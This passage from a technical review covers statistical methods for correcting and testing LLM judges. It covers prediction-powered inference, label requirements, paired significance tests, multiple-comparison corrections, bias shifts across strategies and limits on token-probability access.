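With shared labels, the correction made a wrong conclusion look stronger. The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, and with Gemma 4 as the judge, it was 0.53 and 0.18. Sharing one set of error rates turns that gap into a bias, and dividing by J magnifies it. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. With twice as many labels, its intervals became narrower and excluded the true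 value for both judges.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share labels, but one that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe. On maths questions, the intervals for both judges included zero and the two models were only 0.3 points apart. Rogan–Gladen with shared labels still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie.

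Switching to PPI++ doesn't fully solve the problem when J is very low, as the biology results show. In that case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

### Significance tests with few labels

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that high agreement with human scores doesn't justify running ordinary significance tests on a judge's scores. Researchers often run these tests after checking the judge against some human scores and reporting high agreement. In simulations with ratings, false positives were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive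 rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

One likely reason is that agreement measures mostly reflect random noise. A judge with little noise agrees closely with people, but the low noise also makes a small bias towards one of two systems statistically significant.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI to nine common statistical tests, including four based on ranks. The simulations ran each test in 2,046 situations where the systems did not really differ, with varying judge bias, noise and sample size. The corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5% if the labelled items were a random sample.

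In an artificial example, a developer changes a chatbot's instructions to make its writing plainer, which raises the true quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens the answers. The judge rewards length, so its scores for 60 items show a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. PPI with 15 human-labelled items for each version corrects the difference to +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works without any information about length because people scored a random sample of both versions.

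The package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system. These minimums are meant to keep the statistics valid but don't guarantee precision. With 15 labels alone, the 95% margin of error for a pass rate near 50% is about 25 points, and even a fairly good judge would reduce it only to about 20.

The value of the judge's scores depends on ρ, their correlation with the human scores. With N_lab labelled items out of N in total, the effective number of labels is approximately

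N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ² · (1 − N_lab/N)]

For example, 50 labels among 1,000 items are worth about 81 labels if ρ² is 0.4. Based on the simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2, where the gain may be negligible. These values correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

The labelled items must also be new to the judge's developer. Adjusting the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes on those items makes its errors look smaller than they are on other items. A similar problem arises when the judge matches every label in a small sample, because PPI then treats it as flawless. For yes-or-no verdicts, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

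### Limiting the judge's error rates

With few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fit the true rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restrict the error rates to plausible ranges based on the labelled data. If the judge correctly flags 18 of 20 labelled failures, they restrict its detection rate to a 75% interval, about 0.78 to 0.94. The interval narrows as labels accumulate.

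The restriction reduces variance but introduces some bias. If the ranges are set in the wrong place, collecting more data won't remove that bias, so the method is most attractive when labels are scarce. The theory covers only fixed error rates and doesn't account for using the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the model.

Shen and colleagues estimated the error rate of a toxic-comment classifier and the share of unsafe answers from a chatbot. The restricted fit lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Another version groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. Its error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method. The competitors included a form of PPI++ that also groups the answers.

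### Ranking metrics

A search engine's quality is often measured by Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. People label single results, but the metric has one value per query, so PPI has to be applied at the query level. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) uses the judge's probability that each result is relevant to compute an expected precision for each query, then applies PPI++ to those values.

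The method sums over all 2ᴷ combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, and assumes that the relevance of one result doesn't depend on another. Neither is necessary for Precision@K, because the expected share of relevant results is the average of the K probabilities. The sum over combinations would matter for metrics that depend on which results are relevant together.

On a set of shopping searches, estimating Precision@4 from 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 other queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. Judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly all of this gain. Using the smaller Claude 3 Haiku gave a standard error of 3.86 and cost $79, compared with $946 for Sonnet.

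In a live search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements to rank three versions, and a test on real customers confirmed the order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random guess would be right one time in six.

### When human labels alone do as well

A developer who has human labels can average them without using the judge. In the worked example, this is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, because 200 labels give a margin of error of 6.9 points when averaged and 10.3 points when used to correct the judge. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, with unlimited judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen can have the lower variance only when both are above about 85%. When both are 90%, it has the lower variance only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

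Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is good enough also depends on the task.

PPI++ should be safer, because it can lower the judge's weight to zero. Its inventors wrote that it would always improve on the labelled data alone, but that holds only in large samples. With few labels, the estimate of λ is itself noisy. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost of this noise, assuming unlimited judged items. For scores that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats n human labels only if the correlation between judge and human scores is above

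1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. The remedy is to split the labels in half, choose λ on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the thresholds to 0.35 and 0.21.

Some of the Chatbot Arena comparisons by Chen and colleagues were close to this limit. Their weakest judges had a correlation of about 0.14 with the human votes, and there were only 41 to 49 labels. The judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing useful, because averaging the labels alone would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, slightly narrower than the 27 to 30 points reported for PPI++.

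Better judges help more, but their benefit is limited when the system under test is at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so no unbiased correction that uses only the scores can save more than half of the human labels. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. The judge then makes as many errors as there are bad answers to find, and a judge that passed every answer would also be right 90% of the time. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

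The next table shows roughly how many labels a developer needs for a 95% interval around a pass rate near 50%. It assumes unlimited judged answers and the best possible λ.

| Margin | Human labels only | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.4 | ρ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 77 | 58 | 48 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 307 | 230 | 192 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 854 | 640 | 534 |

For a margin of error of 10 points, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 saves 38 human labels, which might take less time to collect than the judge takes to set up and check. For a margin of 3 points, it saves more than 400.

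## Testing whether a correction works

A developer who fits a correction using human labels needs different labels to check whether it works, because a correction usually looks better on the answers used to fit it than on new ones.

### Separate items for fitting, tuning and testing

For a sound test, the developer divides the items into an estimation set, a tuning set and a test set. The developer computes the correction from the estimation set and uses the tuning set to choose settings, such as the correction's strength or the prompt's wording. The developer doesn't use the test set until everything else is final.

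Without this separation, a developer can mistake a lucky setting for a good one. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt are all 70% accurate and make unrelated errors. On 100 tuning items, the best version will score about 78% by chance, then fall back to 70% on new items. Corrections that use no labels also need fresh test items, because a flexible correction can adapt to the particular pairs it is fitted to, as CalibraEval's curve could.

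All the answers to one prompt should be in the same set. If they are split between sets, a correction that takes the answers as input can learn that answers to that prompt usually fail, and then appear to work on new items because some of them are answers to the same prompt.

Related answers also make a test set look larger than it is, so a chance difference can seem statistically significant. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, *n* answers carry about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, 400 answers, with five per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to about 182 independent answers. The developer can account for this by drawing whole prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each, and recalculating the gain in accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these gains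 is the 95% confidence interval.

### A comparison of nine strategies

Soumik's study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, shows why the remaining steps matter. It compares nine strategies on five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five.

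The study uses three sets of answer pairs. The first has 400 pairs from MT-Bench, where human raters could declare a tie. The second has 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The third has 375 pairs built to measure four biases (position, length, style and authorship).

| Strategy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; a minimal prompt |
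| Rubric | Prompt: five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Prompt: analysis before the verdict |
| Reference-guided | Prompt |
| Position swap | Combines verdicts from both orders; disagreement becomes a tie |
| Same-model ensemble | Combines three verdicts by majority vote |
| Cross-family ensemble | Combines verdicts from different models |
| Combined budget | Both: rubric and reasoning in the prompt, then a position swap |
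| Combined full | Both |

No strategy changes a logit or a numerical score. Even with the rubric, the judge outputs its verdict separately instead of adding up the five ratings. The results therefore don't test contextual calibration, Batch Calibration, PriDe or any other correction based on probabilities. The paper's main tables cover the baseline and four alternatives, with accuracy on MT-Bench before the slash and on LLMBar after it:

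| Judge | Baseline | Position swap | Rubric | Step-by-step | Combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
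| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

### A paired test, worked through

Position swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. The 95% confidence intervals around these figures are 59% to 68% and 64% to 73%. They overlap, so a developer might dismiss the gain as chance. But the same 400 pairs produced both figures, and most of the uncertainty comes from which pairs happened to be in the sample. A paired test removes that part by looking at each pair before and after the correction:

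| | Right after the swap | Wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 242 | 12 |
| Wrong at baseline | 31 | 115 |

McNemar's test uses only the 43 pairs on which one version was right and the other wrong. If swapping made no real difference, about half of the 43 would go each way. The test statistic is

(|31 − 12| − 1)² / (31 + 12) = 7.5

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.006. An ordinary test that treats the two figures as separate samples gives 0.16. The gain is 4.75 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 7.9.

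The test shows that swapping helped on these pairs, but not that it did so by removing position bias. Human raters called 97 of the 400 pairs ties. Flash declared 17 ties at baseline and 51 with swapping, so some of the gain probably came from matching human ties. On LLMBar, every tie is an error, and swapping lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The test items therefore need about the same proportion of ties as the answers the judge will see in use.

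A developer relying on answer shares would have reached the wrong conclusion here. At baseline, Claude chose the first answer 161 times, the second 141 times and a tie 98 times, almost the same as the human raters' counts of 158, 145 and 97. The total variation distance between the two distributions was 0.01, yet Claude had the lowest accuracy of the five judges. The combined budget strategy increased its accuracy by 11.5 points, even though the distance rose to 0.12.

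### Twenty comparisons at once

Five judges and four strategies make 20 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the strategies worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni procedure guards against reporting such a result as a discovery. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/20, 0.05/19, 0.05/18 and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

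Soumik applies this to a regression that accounts for the same pair appearing under several strategies. Five gains on MT-Bench have p-values below 0.05, and three survive the correction:

| Judge and strategy | Gain | p-value | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, combined budget | +11.5 points | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Flash, combined budget | +7.5 points | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Claude, step-by-step | +7.3 points | 0.0009 | Yes |
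| Flash, position swap | +4.7 points | 0.0039 | No |
| Llama, combined budget | +4.5 points | 0.011 | No |

Under McNemar's test, the p-value for Claude with step-by-step reasoning is 0.004, above the threshold of 0.0028, so only the two combined-budget gains remain significant. This is probably why the paper mentions three significant gains in some places and two in others. Even these p-values may be too small, because the analysis treats the 400 pairs as independent, although they come from MT-Bench's 80 questions, an average of five pairs per question.

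On LLMBar, five changes remain significant after the correction, and four of them are losses. The one gain came from step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Position swap significantly lowered accuracy for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. The combined budget strategy lowered Llama's accuracy by 13 points, although it had raised it by 4.5 on MT-Bench. A developer who tested only on MT-Bench would have concluded that the strategy suits Llama in general.

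With the combined budget strategy, Flash scored 71.0% and Claude 69.5%, a difference of six pairs in 400. This supports a claim that Flash was about as good at about a fifteenth of the cost, but not the paper's headline claim that it outperformed the frontier judges.

A result that isn't significant can also mislead, by suggesting that a correction does nothing. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs can reliably reveal gains of only 4 to 5 points or more. Suppose a correction makes one version right and the other wrong on 10% of items. To detect its net gain in four tests out of five, a developer needs about:

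| True gain in accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 |
| 2 points | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 7,800 |

Many logit corrections improve strong judges by a point or less, and few developers have enough labelled items to confirm such a small improvement. However, measuring the flip rate requires no labels and can show whether the bias itself has shrunk.

### Biases outside the target

Higher accuracy can make a judge look less biased when the correction has only replaced one bias with another. To catch this, the developer measures every suspected bias before and after the correction, including those it doesn't target. Soumik's constructed pairs allow such a check. Each score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature minus the share for the other answer, so an unbiased judge scores 0:

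| Judge | Style, baseline | Length, baseline | Length, step-by-step | Length, combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

The strategy that raised Claude's accuracy most also changed its slight preference for shorter answers into a preference for longer ones. Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers under the combined budget strategy. A score from 50 pairs can be off by up to 0.28, so the individual changes are uncertain. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini Pro's preference for markdown formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. But the combined strategy, which also includes reasoning, left Gemini Pro's score at 0.74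 and raised Claude's to 0.73.

The style bias also depends on the subject. For maths questions, Gemini Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time, with scores of 1.00. For creative writing, Gemini Pro scored 0.25 and Claude 0.00, while GPT-4o preferred plain prose, at −0.45. A test set with only one kind of question could easily miss this variation.

The position bias test used pairs of identical answers and allowed the judge to declare a tie. Every judge scored at most 0.04, which Soumik calls negligible. A low score shows that the judge recognises identical texts, but order could still affect its verdicts on different ones. On MT-Bench, swapping the order of the answers raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83 and Llama's from 14 to 67, and a new tie arises when the verdicts from the two orders differ.

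An earlier version of the length analysis mistakenly scored the verdicts by position instead of actual length, even though the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. The paper corrects the numbers but still includes the claim that all the judges preferred the shorter answer.

Testing many biases separately increases the number of comparisons. *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead uses one Bayesian regression to assess several properties of a judge together. A joint model can also separate overlapping preferences, such as those for formatting and length when formatted answers tend to be longer.

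### After a change of model or prompt

Passing a test shows only that a correction works for one judge with one prompt, so a developer who treats the result as permanent can end up trusting a correction that no longer works. When Bhatt and Ivanova moved RBCorr's shifts to another model or prompt, most of them failed. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* advises checking the judge against expert labels again whenever its underlying model changes or the product changes fundamentally.

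Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models through general names that providers can redirect to newer versions, so rerunning the same code could test different judges without anyone noticing. Recording the exact version avoids this where the provider offers one.

Adding a criterion to the prompt can also move the judge's threshold. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), judges often found a violation when they checked a rule alone but not when they checked the same rule as part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, decided that telling a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin broke a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the response against the whole rulebook. Every model in the study became less consistent as the number of rules increased, and the errors were almost always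 towards leniency. Prompting for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. A shift estimated with one criterion in the prompt may therefore be too small once there are ten.

### What blocks logit corrections

Corrections that need token probabilities can't be tested on many current judges, because those judges don't return the probabilities. Hsiao describes shrinking access to them, and users report the same on the companies' forums. According to *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, neither model in the title returned token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had.

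OpenAI's restrictions on log-probabilities depend on the request settings. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that says reasoning models don't support them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user got log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but the returned list was empty when the request also enforced a fixed output format. These are individual reports and interfaces change, so a developer should send a test request before planning a logit correction.

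The restrictions conflict with common advice on setting up a judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends a high reasoning level and a fixed output format in which the explanation precedes the verdict. These two settings removed the probabilities in the OpenAI reports.

Reasoning causes a problem even when the interface returns everything. If *r* stands for the reasoning that the judge writes about answer *x*, its overall probability of "Yes" is

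P(Yes | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(Yes | x, r)

where the sum covers all the reasoning it could have written. The last token shows only P(Yes | *x*, *r*) for the one text that the judge did write. After a paragraph concluding that an answer is correct, "Yes" is nearly certain, however easily the judge might have written the opposite paragraph.

Suppose the final "Yes" has a probability of 99.9%, which is 6.9 in log-odds. Subtracting a default preference of 1.5 leaves 5.4, or 99.6%, so the verdict is still "Yes". Few studies have directly measured this effect in judges that reason before giving a verdict. The closest evidence comes from Qi, Dantsev and Sun, who found near-certain verdicts in structured replies.

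Repeated sampling avoids both obstacles. If a judge reasons from scratch 20 times and outputs "Yes" 15 times, adding half a reply to each option gives log-odds of log(15.5/5.5) = 1.04. Subtracting 1.5 now changes the verdict to "No". But an estimate from 20 replies is typically off by about 0.5, and every item requires 20 calls.

Turning the reasoning off would also restore useful probabilities, but it could lose more accuracy than the correction gains. Apollo Research (2026) found that a high setting for built-in reasoning substantially improved small and mid-sized judges, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, but barely changed frontier judges. The output format in these tests still required a long written explanation, so frontier judges might lose accuracy if they had to answer immediately. In Soumik's LLMBar test, asking Claude for step-by-step analysis added 13 points, much more than logit corrections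 usually gain on a strong judge.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a method for auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. The method has three parts, which cover stability, agreement with people and the use of several judges. It overlaps only partly with the test above because it audits a judge rather than a correction.

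To test stability, Google recommends scoring the same output several times and calculating the variance. Large swings suggest a vague rubric. This test measures noise, so it can't show whether a correction has reduced bias.

Google recommends measuring a judge's agreement with people using statistics that correct for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most outputs are valid. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, an AICET project from the National University of Singapore, 14 models evaluated feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 90% of outputs were valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only about 0.25. Reporting the two rates separately is even clearer, because it shows whether the judge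 is too lenient or too strict.

One of the third part's two recommendations is to give each criterion its own judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. This is sensible, but the results of Liao and colleagues suggest that judges will become stricter when they score a criterion on its own, so the developer would need to re-estimate any correction.

The other is to run at least two different models and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models share biases. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown, so a panel of those four would have agreed on it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, found that judge panels were 8 to 22 points less accurate than the same number of independent judges would have been. The best single judge did at least as well as the full panel in every condition. If nine judges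 are equivalent to two independent ones, their average correlation is about 0.44 by the formula given above for related answers. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. The Apple study suggests that the benefit may be small, since established methods of combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap. However, Apollo Research found that averaging a panel of models from several providers consistently beat rerunning one model. The two findings are compatible, because a panel can beat repeated runs of a typical judge without beating the best judge. But a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best.

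The next table compares the steps of the test with Google's October guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, and with the advice from Chrome for Developers. A dash means the source doesn't mention that step.

| Step | October guidance | Chrome for Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test items | – | 15 to 20 new items |
| Answers to one prompt kept together | – | – |
| Paired test against raw verdicts | – | – |
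| Allowance for many comparisons | – | – |
| Biases outside the target | Lists common biases | – |
| Repeat after a change | Watch for models diverging | Yes |

The Chrome guide comes closer to a full test, but its samples are too small for firm conclusions. On 20 test items, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. If one output in ten is bad, about two of the 20 will be bad, and with only two, the measured share of bad outputs caught can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The guide also recommends resampling the labelled data ten times to show that high scores aren't luck. Resampling shows how much the scores vary but can't detect overfitting, because it reuses the items the developer consulted when refining the prompt.
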